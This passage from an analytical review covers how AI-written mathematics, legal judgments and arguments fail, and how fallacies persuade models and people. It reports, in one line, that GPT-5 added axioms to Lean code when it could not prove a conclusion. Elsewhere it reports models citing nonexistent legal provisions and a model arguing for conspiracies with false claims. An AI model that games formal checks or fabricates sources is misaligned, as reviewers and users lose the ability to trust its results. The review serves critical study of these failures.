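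Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that another 14 manuscripts had needed repairs by October 10, which they say is normal for research mathematics. That brings the total to 17 of 722, or 2.4%, in four days. Readers can't have checked most of the manuscripts in that time, so the true share with faults may well be higher.

The withdrawals show how one small error can spread through arguments that rely on one another. Leech and colleagues describe a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof uses two other new results from the same release. An expert who finds no error in the 62 pages has checked only that the theorem follows from those results, and would have to read two more papers to know whether they hold.

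Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. The three withdrawn manuscripts had none. Lean probably kept some errors out of the manuscripts that included it, because a wrong sign will usually stop a formal proof from going through. But the three withdrawals are weak evidence for this. They all go back to a single error, and an error placed at random would have landed on a manuscript without code about 55% of the time.

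A paper's having Lean code also doesn't mean that its main theorem has been formally checked. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mastodon, the post says that for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code (about 13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code always covered the main theorem. It had supplied code to go with each paper, and some of the formal versions were apparently unfinished.

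Concluding that a paper's theorem is proved because the accompanying code was checked in Lean is itself a non sequitur unless somebody has compared the theorem with its formal statement. Leech and colleagues noted on October 10 that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena reported that people still had not systematically run the tests needed before trusting AI-written Lean code. One thing to check for is added axioms, like the ones GPT-5 used when it could not prove a conclusion.

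When the code covers the main theorem, it saves experts much of the work. One of the manuscripts is a 199-page proof about where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, a question closely tied to how prime numbers are distributed. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard library. A specialist can compare those nine lines with the claimed theorem far faster than they can read the whole proof. Experts don't have this shortcut for the roughly 400 manuscripts without code.

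In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises better citations and clearer exposition in future releases. These changes should make the proofs easier to read, but they won't make hidden sign errors less likely.

### Judgments for a Polish legal examination

There is no proof assistant for checking legal arguments. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the qualifying examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. In the written part, a candidate has two hours to decide a case and write a judgment. The pass mark is 50 out of 100, and a fundamental error means failure whatever the score.

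The study covers only three judgments, one from each model. The official examination jury and GPT-4o both marked them, and GPT-4o received the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis of the case. The table lists the jury's score first, then GPT-4o's.

| Writer of the judgment | Legal provisions (out of 30) | Facts (out of 30) | Logic (out of 10) | Total (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
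| GPT-4.1 | 0 / 28 | 5 / 27 | 7 / 10 | 37 / 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 / 28 | 8 / 27 | 5 / 9 | 30 / 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 0 / 28 | 4 / 25 | 0 / 9 | 8 / 85 |

The jury failed all three, while GPT-4o would have passed them all comfortably and barely distinguished between them. The jury's score for GPT-4.1 was 29 points higher than its score for Bielik, a much smaller Polish model whose judgment the jury found close to unintelligible. GPT-4o's scores for the two differed by three points.

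According to Karp and colleagues, even the jury at first thought the judgments were legally sound, because they were well written and formatted like real ones. On closer reading, the jury changed its mind because the models had cited provisions that don't exist or don't apply, and had drawn conclusions from earlier rulings that had little to do with the case. GPT-4.1 confused the content of a bid with its supporting documents, and so spent part of its judgment on a problem that wasn't in the case.

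The jury found the decision in Claude 4 Sonnet's judgment largely correct but the reasoning for it inconsistent and flawed. GPT-4o gave this judgment its highest score.

The table shows that GPT-4o overrated the judgments mainly on legal provisions and facts. It gave GPT-4.1's judgment 51 more points than the jury did, and these two categories account for 50 of them. For Claude's judgment, they account for 47 of the 60 extra points. Logic accounts for only 3 extra points for GPT-4.1 and 4 for Claude. Ignorance of Polish procurement law may explain part of this, but not all of it, because GPT-4o had the correct analysis to compare with. It seems to have given credit for citing provisions and discussing facts without checking whether they supported the decision.

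All four models are now outdated, and one case marked by one weak judge can't show how a current model would do. The jury marked the judgments after the official examination had finished, so it probably knew that models had written them, which may have made it stricter. According to the published summary of its comments, the jury criticized Claude for naming a panel of one where the case needed three, and GPT-4.1 for naming a larger panel where the case needed one. Both models were deciding the same case, so one of these criticisms must be wrong.

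### Cases from the European Court of Human Rights

A newer study has more cases and much stronger models. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave GPT-5.4 the facts of 30 recent cases on freedom of expression and asked it to assess whether the state had violated the right. The Court normally works through four questions:

1. Did the state interfere with someone's freedom of expression?
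2. Did the interference have a basis in law?
3. Did it pursue a legitimate aim, such as public safety?
4. Was it necessary in a democratic society?

GPT-5.4 answered each case three times, each time with a different prompt. One prompt gave no guidance on how to reason, another set out the four questions, and the third was based on the Court's guide to the subject. Three senior law students with training in the Court's case law then rated 60 of the responses, covering 22 cases. They could see the Court's reasoning and scored each response from 1 to 5 on how fully it dealt with each question, or 0 if it left the question out. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro also rated responses by the same rules.

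The students and the model judges both rated the reasoning as fullest when the prompt set out the four questions, with average scores of 4.45 from the students and 4.13 from the models. Agreement within each group about individual responses was much lower, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 among the model judges and only 0.09 among the students.

The students' ratings were more consistent than their near-random alpha suggests. They were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but because they gave nearly everything a 4 or a 5, alpha counts most of that agreement as chance.

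Raina and colleagues also compared each judge with the average of the three students. The correlations were weak, from 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.33 for GPT-5.5. They conclude that the models share a pattern of their own and can't replace human raters.

That conclusion may be too strong, because noise in the students' scores limits how closely any judge can match them. If one student's scores have a reliability of 0.09, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of three:

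(3 × 0.09) / (1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23

Even a judge that perfectly captured what the students had in common would then reach a correlation of only about √0.23, or 0.48. GPT-5.5, the strongest judge, reached 0.33, about two-thirds of that. The calculation is rough, since alpha is not quite the measure that the formula assumes, but it suggests that GPT-5.5 was closer to the students than 0.33 implies. The high agreement among the judges could come from careful rating or from a shared bias, and the students' scores are too noisy to show which.

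### Reasoning quality and correct predictions

GPT-5.4's predictions were little or no better than always predicting a violation. The Court found a violation in 17 of the 22 cases, so that rule would be right 77% of the time. GPT-5.4 was also right in 17 cases with two of the prompts, and in 18 with the unguided prompt. The prompt that produced the fullest reasoning did not produce better predictions.

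The same was true of individual responses. Across the 60 that the students rated, those with correct predictions averaged 4.27 for fullness and those with wrong ones 4.20, a correlation of 0.08. With so few responses, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.18 and 0.33. Wrong predictions were also rare and the students' scores were noisy, so the study could have missed a modest relationship. In this sample, a correct prediction was a poor guide to how thorough the reasoning was, but the two may still be related in general.

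The scores also do not measure whether the conclusion follows. A response can deal fully with all four questions and still draw the wrong conclusion from its own answers. In one case, about printed material sent to a prisoner in Turkey, GPT-5.4 wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" finding the interference unlawful. An unlawful interference is a violation, so the analysis should have ended there. Instead, the response moved on to the remaining questions as if the case were still undecided. A reader could not identify this error from a low score for thoroughness.

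In the same case, the Court accepted that prison staff can't reasonably check large numbers of photocopies for hidden messages, whereas officially published books pose less of a risk. GPT-5.4's assessment omitted this practical point. A person could check every inference in the response without noticing the omission, so Raina and colleagues needed readers who knew how the Court reasons.

### How often models commit fallacies

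Raina and colleagues report that GPT-5.4's recurring faults across the cases were giving vague conclusions where the Court was firm, relying on national rulings that a higher court had overturned, discussing proportionality only briefly, leaning towards finding a violation, and citing too many paragraphs. Relying on an overturned ruling is close to a faulty appeal to authority, since one of Walton's critical questions is whether other experts agree. Most of the other faults don't match any standard fallacy.

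The study doesn't include counts of each fault, and the Polish jury's scores don't record fallacies by type, so neither can show how often a model commits a fallacy when asked for an ordinary argument. Collections like Kanke's can't either, because the models in them wrote fallacies on request.

Running a fallacy detector over a large sample of model output would be a quick way to get a number, but the raw count would be misleading. If 5% of the arguments are fallacious, a detector that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would flag 13.5% of the sample, nearly three times the true rate. If the detector's error rates are known, they can be used to correct the count:

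true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.05, as it should. But the result is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. Using 12% instead of 10% would lower the estimate to about 2%. Touché's organizers found that false alarm rates can vary by more than this between collections of texts.

Experts could estimate the rate of flawed arguments by reading a random sample. With 500 arguments and a true rate of 5%, the margin of error would be about two percentage points, not counting disagreements among the experts. To learn whether models reason worse than the people they write for, the experts would also need to read arguments by people on the same questions, without knowing which arguments came from models.

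## Experiments on how fallacies persuade models and people

The harm a fallacious argument does depends on whether anyone accepts it. Detection benchmarks don't measure this, because each question directly asks whether an argument contains a fallacy. In a persuasion experiment, researchers ask for an answer or a belief, present an argument without warning that it may be fallacious, and check whether the answer or belief has changed.

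Someone can do well on a test of spotting fallacies and badly on a test of resisting them, or the reverse. A reader may notice that an argument is faulty and still be persuaded by it, or may miss the fault and reject the conclusion anyway because it conflicts with an opinion they already hold.

### Arguing a model out of a correct answer

LOGICOM, which Amirreza Payandeh and colleagues published in 2024, tested whether fallacies persuade language models in staged debates. One participant argued for a position on a debatable topic, such as whether the school day should be longer, a model argued back, and a moderator oversaw the exchange. Models often changed their position in response to fallacious arguments.

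Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, object that a model which changes its mind on such a topic may only have moved from one reasonable opinion to another. Their benchmark, LoFa, therefore uses 1,952 factual questions with answers that can be checked in Wikipedia. For each question, models wrote arguments for a wrong answer using ten types of fallacy. A trial has up to three steps:

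1. The model answers a question, such as which element is most abundant in the Earth's crust. The trial continues only if the answer is correct (oxygen).
2. The model reads the bare claim that the most abundant element is not oxygen. If it accepts this, the trial ends.
3. The model reads up to three arguments for the false claim, all using the same type of fallacy. After each one it answers the original question again, and the trial ends if the answer is now wrong.

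The second step removes cases in which the model would change its answer after a simple contradiction. The resistance score, LFR@k, is the probability that a model avoids the wrong answer through *k* arguments, given that it first answered correctly and kept its answer after the simple contradiction.

LFR@k = trials with no wrong answer after *k* arguments / trials that passed both screening steps

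Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and then accepts the bare false claim on 10 of those, leaving 70 trials. If it keeps its correct answer in 63 of them after the first argument, 56 after the second and 49 after the third, then LFR@1 is 63/70 = 0.9, LFR@2 is 0.8 and LFR@3 is 0.7.

The score counts "don't know" as resistance. A model that resists in 49 of 70 trials scores 0.7, but if 14 of those 49 answers are "don't know", it still gives the right answer in only 35 of the 70 trials, or half.

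The screening also leaves different models with different questions. If a model readily accepts bare claims, the screening removes the questions where it was least confident, so its score depends on the ones where it was most confident. This may make weak models look better than they are.

### Which fallacies worked

For three of the models, the table shows the percentage of eligible trials in which the model resisted all three arguments, averaged over LoFa's four sets of questions.

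| Fallacy | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivocation | 29.4 | 55.6 | 86.8 |
| Straw man | 57.0 | 58.5 | 85.5 |
| Appeal to authority | 80.1 | 40.4 | 80.2 |
| False dilemma | 73.9 | 67.5 | 90.9 |
| Hasty generalization | 85.2 | 75.7 | 94.1 |
| Slippery slope | 88.1 | 73.3 | 87.9 |

All six models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so these numbers are weak evidence about current ones. Equivocation persuaded Llama 3.1 405B in about 70% of trials and DeepSeek-V3 in about 13%. GPT-3.5 was most susceptible to appeals to authority.

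Shen and colleagues conclude that models are more vulnerable to fallacies of "distraction and distortion" than to those of flawed reasoning or evidence, but equivocation and straw men account for most of the difference. Ad hominem attacks and red herrings also belong to the first group, yet the largest Llama model resisted both about 90% of the time, more often than it resisted false dilemmas, which belong to the second.

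They also report that resistance improves with model size. This is true on average within the Llama family, but the scores against equivocation were 26.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 20.3% for the 70-billion-parameter model and 29.4% for the largest.

One of the published conversations shows how equivocation worked on Llama 3.1 70B. Asked which country would host the 2022 World Cup, the model correctly chose Qatar. The persuader argued that Brazil "hosted" the tournament, first through its football culture and then by supplying players. The model replied that "host" normally means the country that organizes the event, and kept its answer. The persuader then argued that a Brazilian broadcaster's streaming rights made Brazil a host for half a continent. The model called the persuader "a master of semantic pivots", conceded that Brazil was hosting "in a sense", and changed its answer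 to Brazil.

The model changed its answer even though it had identified the fallacy and described it accurately. A detection benchmark would have given it credit for the detection.

### Invented facts in the arguments

Shen and colleagues attribute these changes to the fallacious reasoning, since the models had already rejected the bare claim. But the arguments also contain false "facts" supporting the wrong answer. Before writing the arguments, the system had DeepSeek-R1 invent these "facts", with instructions to include made-up studies and precise figures.

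One argument about the Earth's crust, labeled as an appeal to authority, cites the chair of an international geological body, whose team supposedly analyzed 10,000 samples and found that silicon makes up 62% of the crust's mass. The conclusion that silicon is the most abundant element follows from this invented figure. A model that changes its answer here has accepted a false premise but may have reasoned correctly from it.

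Something similar happened in a conversation with GPT-3.5 about whether students learn faster when teaching matches their "learning style". The persuader cited a supposed analysis showing scores 47% higher, then endorsements from experts and institutions. GPT-3.5's answer changed from the right one to "don't know", which counts as resistance, and eventually to a wrong one. Such evidence, if real, should also shift a reasonable person's view.

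The second screening step can't separate these causes, because it presents the bare claim without any evidence. It also presents the claim only once, whereas the model then receives up to three arguments in a row, so repeated attempts alone could persuade it. Two further conditions would help separate the causes. One would present the same invented facts without a fallacy, and the other would repeat the bare claim as often as the arguments. If models were persuaded just as often under either condition, the fallacies would have contributed little.

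The checks on the arguments don't establish that they were all fallacious either. A model had to pick which of the ten fallacies fit each argument best, and the published prompt gave it no way to answer "none". This check could confirm the type of a fallacy but was unlikely to identify an argument that wasn't fallacious.

The equivocation results are better evidence of faulty inference. In the example about the Earth's crust, the argument for silicon relies on redefining "abundant" as standing alone or being structurally necessary, not on an invented study. Accepting that redefinition and then answering the original question in its ordinary sense is a reasoning error.

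LOGICOM may have the better comparison on this point, despite its debatable topics, because LoFa doesn't compare fallacies with ordinary arguments. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* reports that models in LOGICOM were convinced substantially more often when the persuader used fallacies.

Shen and colleagues also told GPT-4 to think step by step on one of the four question sets. Resistance rose by 7 to 13 percentage points for most fallacies but fell by about 2 points for appeals to authority. The prompt for the final answer still included an instruction not to add any explanation, so it isn't clear how much reasoning GPT-4 wrote before choosing.

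### Noticing a fallacy in conversation

LoFa measures whether a model's answer changes, but not whether the model noticed anything wrong with the argument. *Beyond Detection* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies what models notice when nobody mentions fallacies. Its Chinese benchmark, ISFallacy, has about 50,000 items, made by combining 1,260 scenarios with five kinds of relationship and eight personality traits. GPT-4 Turbo drafted the scenarios, and three annotators with master's degrees corrected them.

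In each scenario, the tested model plays a character who hears a fallacious remark and replies. An interviewer, presented as a close friend, then asks whether the character would act on the remark, and why. In one scenario, a farmer recommends a new variety of apple based on feedback from ten customers. A reply counted as showing awareness of the fallacy if it objected that ten people can't represent the whole market, but not if it called the feedback a good reason to buy in bulk.

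Niu and colleagues compared this with asking directly whether the text contained a fallacy. The table shows the percentage of fallacies each model detected.

| Model | Asked directly | Noticed in first reply | Noticed by the end of the interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.6 | 11.6 | 21.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 94.3 | 18.7 | 27.1 |
| GLM-4 | 59.5 | 14.0 | 31.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 86.3 | 29.4 | 38.2 |
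| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.9 | 36.0 | 52.7 |

On average, the models caught 80.5% of the fallacies when asked and 34.2% in conversation. Niu and colleagues report the gap as 88.54% versus 34.22%, but the first figure is an F1 score and the second is a share of scenarios, so the two aren't directly comparable.

The F1 scores also indicate that every item in the direct test was fallacious. GPT-4 Turbo's recall of 0.943, for example, gives its reported F1 of 0.971 only if precision is 1:

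2 × 1 × 0.943 / (1 + 0.943) = 0.971

The same holds for the other four models. Every model, including the weak ones, had a precision of 1, which makes sense only if there were no good arguments to flag by mistake. A program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Some of the apparent skill in the first column may therefore be only a tendency to answer "yes".

The conversational figures have the opposite problem, because a model may detect a fallacy without mentioning it. The friendly interviewer was meant to draw out these unspoken objections, and awareness did rise at that stage. But the results also depended heavily on the assigned personality. GPT-4 Turbo identified 59.6% of fallacies when playing a critical character, 8.9% when playing a submissive one and 4.8% when playing an insecure one. Since the underlying model was the same, much of this variation probably reflects how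 the model plays each character.

The result still matters because users benefit only from what a chatbot tells them, and one set up to be agreeable may not mention a faulty argument that it could have identified. GPT-4 Turbo detected 38.5% of fallacies in scenarios about conflict but only 17.9% in scenarios where people made concessions to each other. It did best on false dilemmas (51.9%) and worst on appeals to emotion (15.7%).

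In Niu and colleagues' strictest test, DeepSeek-R1 had to say that there was a fallacy, name the type, explain the faulty reasoning in context and state the condition under which the fallacy occurs. Under these requirements, its success rate in first replies fell from 36.0% to 2.1%. The test seems too strict for conversation, since someone who tells the farmer that ten customers aren't enough has found the fault without calling it a hasty generalization.

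### Rejecting the proposal but missing the fallacy

In another ISFallacy scenario, one person in a discussion supports teaching philosophy in high schools. The other makes an *ad hominem* argument, saying it's hard to believe that anyone without systematic training in philosophy could take a correct view of the question. The model playing the supporter was asked whether it would abandon the proposal and said no. It cited only the benefits of studying philosophy and never objected that the remark was about the supporter's education instead of the proposal.

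The model was right to keep its position, and LoFa's method would have counted this as resistance. But a model that keeps its position only because it already agrees with it would presumably also keep a wrong position against a good argument. Together with the World Cup conversation, this case shows why recognizing fallacies and resisting them need to be measured separately. Llama recognized the fallacy but gave in, whereas the model defending philosophy held firm without recognizing the fallacy.

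Experiments on resistance should therefore include good arguments for true answers that the model initially rejects. A model that reasons well should change its answer in those trials and keep it in the others. LoFa starts only from correct answers, so it can't distinguish models that judge arguments well from models that keep their answers whatever the argument.

### Emotional rewriting and human readers

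The October 2025 study *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* tested whether models can make fallacies harder for people to recognize. It used 200 short fallacious arguments from LOGIC, 40 of each of five types. Four models rewrote them in emotional language, producing 800 more arguments. The models used loaded words or added a vivid image or a personal story.

One original argument was that ferrets must make wonderful pets because more and more people keep them. The rewritten version added a sentence inviting the reader to imagine the joy of watching ferrets dart around the room. The addition doesn't improve the reasoning, but it gives the reader something pleasant to think about besides the inference.

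The readers were native English speakers in the US or UK with some higher education, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Three people read each batch of 50 arguments. For each argument, they chose the strongest emotion they felt, picked one of the five fallacies or "none", and rated how convincing the argument was from 1 to 5.

Rewriting arguments in emotional language made readers slightly less likely to see a fallacy and somewhat worse at identifying its type. They labeled about 91% of the original arguments and 86% of the rewritten ones as fallacious. Their macro F1 for identifying the type was 0.563 on the originals and between 0.380 and 0.533 on the rewritten versions, depending on the model and technique, an average relative drop of about 14.5%.

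Rewriting the arguments raised ratings of how convincing they were by only 0.04 standard deviations. The average rating for all arguments was 1.67 out of 5. A reader can confuse false causality with faulty generalization and still find the argument poor.

Some of the drop in F1 may also come from changes to the arguments. In one example of storytelling, the original argument is that the paranormal is real because the speaker has experienced something paranormal. In the rewritten version, the speaker and some friends also explored a haunted hotel and "captured some compelling evidence". With this new premise, a reader might reasonably stop calling the argument circular. In a preliminary check, human annotators found that rewriting had preserved the original fallacy in 89% of cases. The study dropped one of the original four techniques because it often disrupted the reasoning, which should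 have reduced such changes.

The study also compared readers' performance according to the emotion they reported.

| Emotion felt | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 0.528 |
| Anger | 0.501 |
| Surprise | 0.464 |
| Disgust | 0.461 |
| None | 0.437 |
| Sadness | 0.337 |
| Fear | 0.283 |

Readers did worse when they felt fear than when they felt no emotion (p = 0.023), and the result for sadness was borderline (p = 0.054). They did better when they felt enjoyment than when they felt no emotion, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.156). Readers also rated arguments as more convincing when they felt fear, sadness or enjoyment.

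Fear and sadness may impair reasoning, as the study suggests, but it did not randomly assign these emotions to readers. Models mostly failed to evoke the intended emotions, so the analysis uses the emotions readers reported. Missing a fallacy could also cause fear, because a reader who doesn't notice the fault in an alarming argument has more reason to fear its conclusion. Fear was also the emotion readers reported least often, which makes its score less certain.

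Because all 1,000 arguments were fallacious, the results can't show whether emotional language makes people worse at telling good arguments from bad ones or more lenient towards both. If the study had included good arguments, leniency would have led people to wrongly judge fewer of them fallacious.

### False facts and friendly chatbots

Experiments that change people's beliefs usually involve false information as well as reasoning. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The model argued for or against the theory, and its instructions allowed it to lie. It could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Later corrections reversed the increase.

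When Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate information, its arguments for conspiracies became far less effective. This suggests that much of the persuasion came from false claims, which adds to the doubt about whether fallacies were responsible for LoFa's results. But the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of false claims and fallacies, because a model can build a fallacy entirely from true statements, and the instruction may also have made the model's reasoning more careful.

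*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong. In 2026, researchers at Radboud University varied fluency and factual error separately in chatbot dialogues. This is a good design because it can show whether fluent wording hides errors or just makes everything more believable.

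Both experiments tested facts rather than inference. A user can catch a wrong date or dosage by looking it up, but looking up the premises of a non sequitur may only confirm that they are true. The same design could test inference if the chatbot gave only true premises and researchers varied whether its conclusion followed from them.

### Teaching people to recognize fallacies

People might resist fallacies better if they learned how fallacies work. In *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) built LFTutor, a tutor that debates with a learner who believes a fallacious argument is sound. It uses Socratic questioning, asking learners to examine their own reasons instead of telling them the answer.

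LFTutor divides the learner's argument into a claim, the evidence for it, and the assumption that links the two. Suppose a learner says that a candidate is unfit for office because a friend was involved in scandals. The evidence is the friend's scandals, and the assumption is that they reflect on the candidate. The tutor asks for a case in which the friend's behavior harmed the candidate's work. It asks for missing evidence before it challenges an assumption, and it attacks the argument as a whole only when no part is missing. A second model checks that each reply follows the chosen strategy.

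Twenty people debated with LFTutor and with an ordinary GPT-4o tutor for 5 to 10 rounds each. They discussed texts from US presidential debates that they had considered logically valid. They rated LFTutor more helpful for understanding fallacies, with an average of 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.35 for the GPT-4o tutor (p = 0.01).

Participants rated the tutor, but Shi and colleagues report no test of whether participants could recognize more fallacies afterwards, so the study doesn't show that anyone learned to do so. People may enjoy a challenging conversation and rate it as useful without being able to apply it to the next argument they read.

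Its simulated debates do provide more evidence about how easily models abandon a correct position. GPT-4o also played a learner who defended a fallacious text, in 1,000 debates with each tutor. The ordinary tutor had instructions to convince the learner that the text was fallacious, but a model judge found that the tutor kept to this position in only 8.7% of the debates, compared with 87.9% for LFTutor. The judge was imperfect, but its mistakes alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

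This tutor's firmness is good only if the text really is fallacious. Scandals involving a candidate's friend can be relevant, for example if the candidate appointed that friend to office and ignored warnings. A tutor that always treats the text as fallacious could teach people to reject reasonable arguments. A test of learning would need to include some good arguments to detect this.

Help from a model can also improve people's answers without improving their skills. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2026), 67 people spent a month judging whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake and discussing their judgments with an AI system. Their performance improved by 21% while they had its help, but their ability to judge new items without it declined by 15.3% over the month. The study was about false news, and the AI system wasn't a Socratic tutor, so the same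 decline may not occur with fallacies. Still, it shows that researchers need to test learners on new arguments after the tutoring ends.
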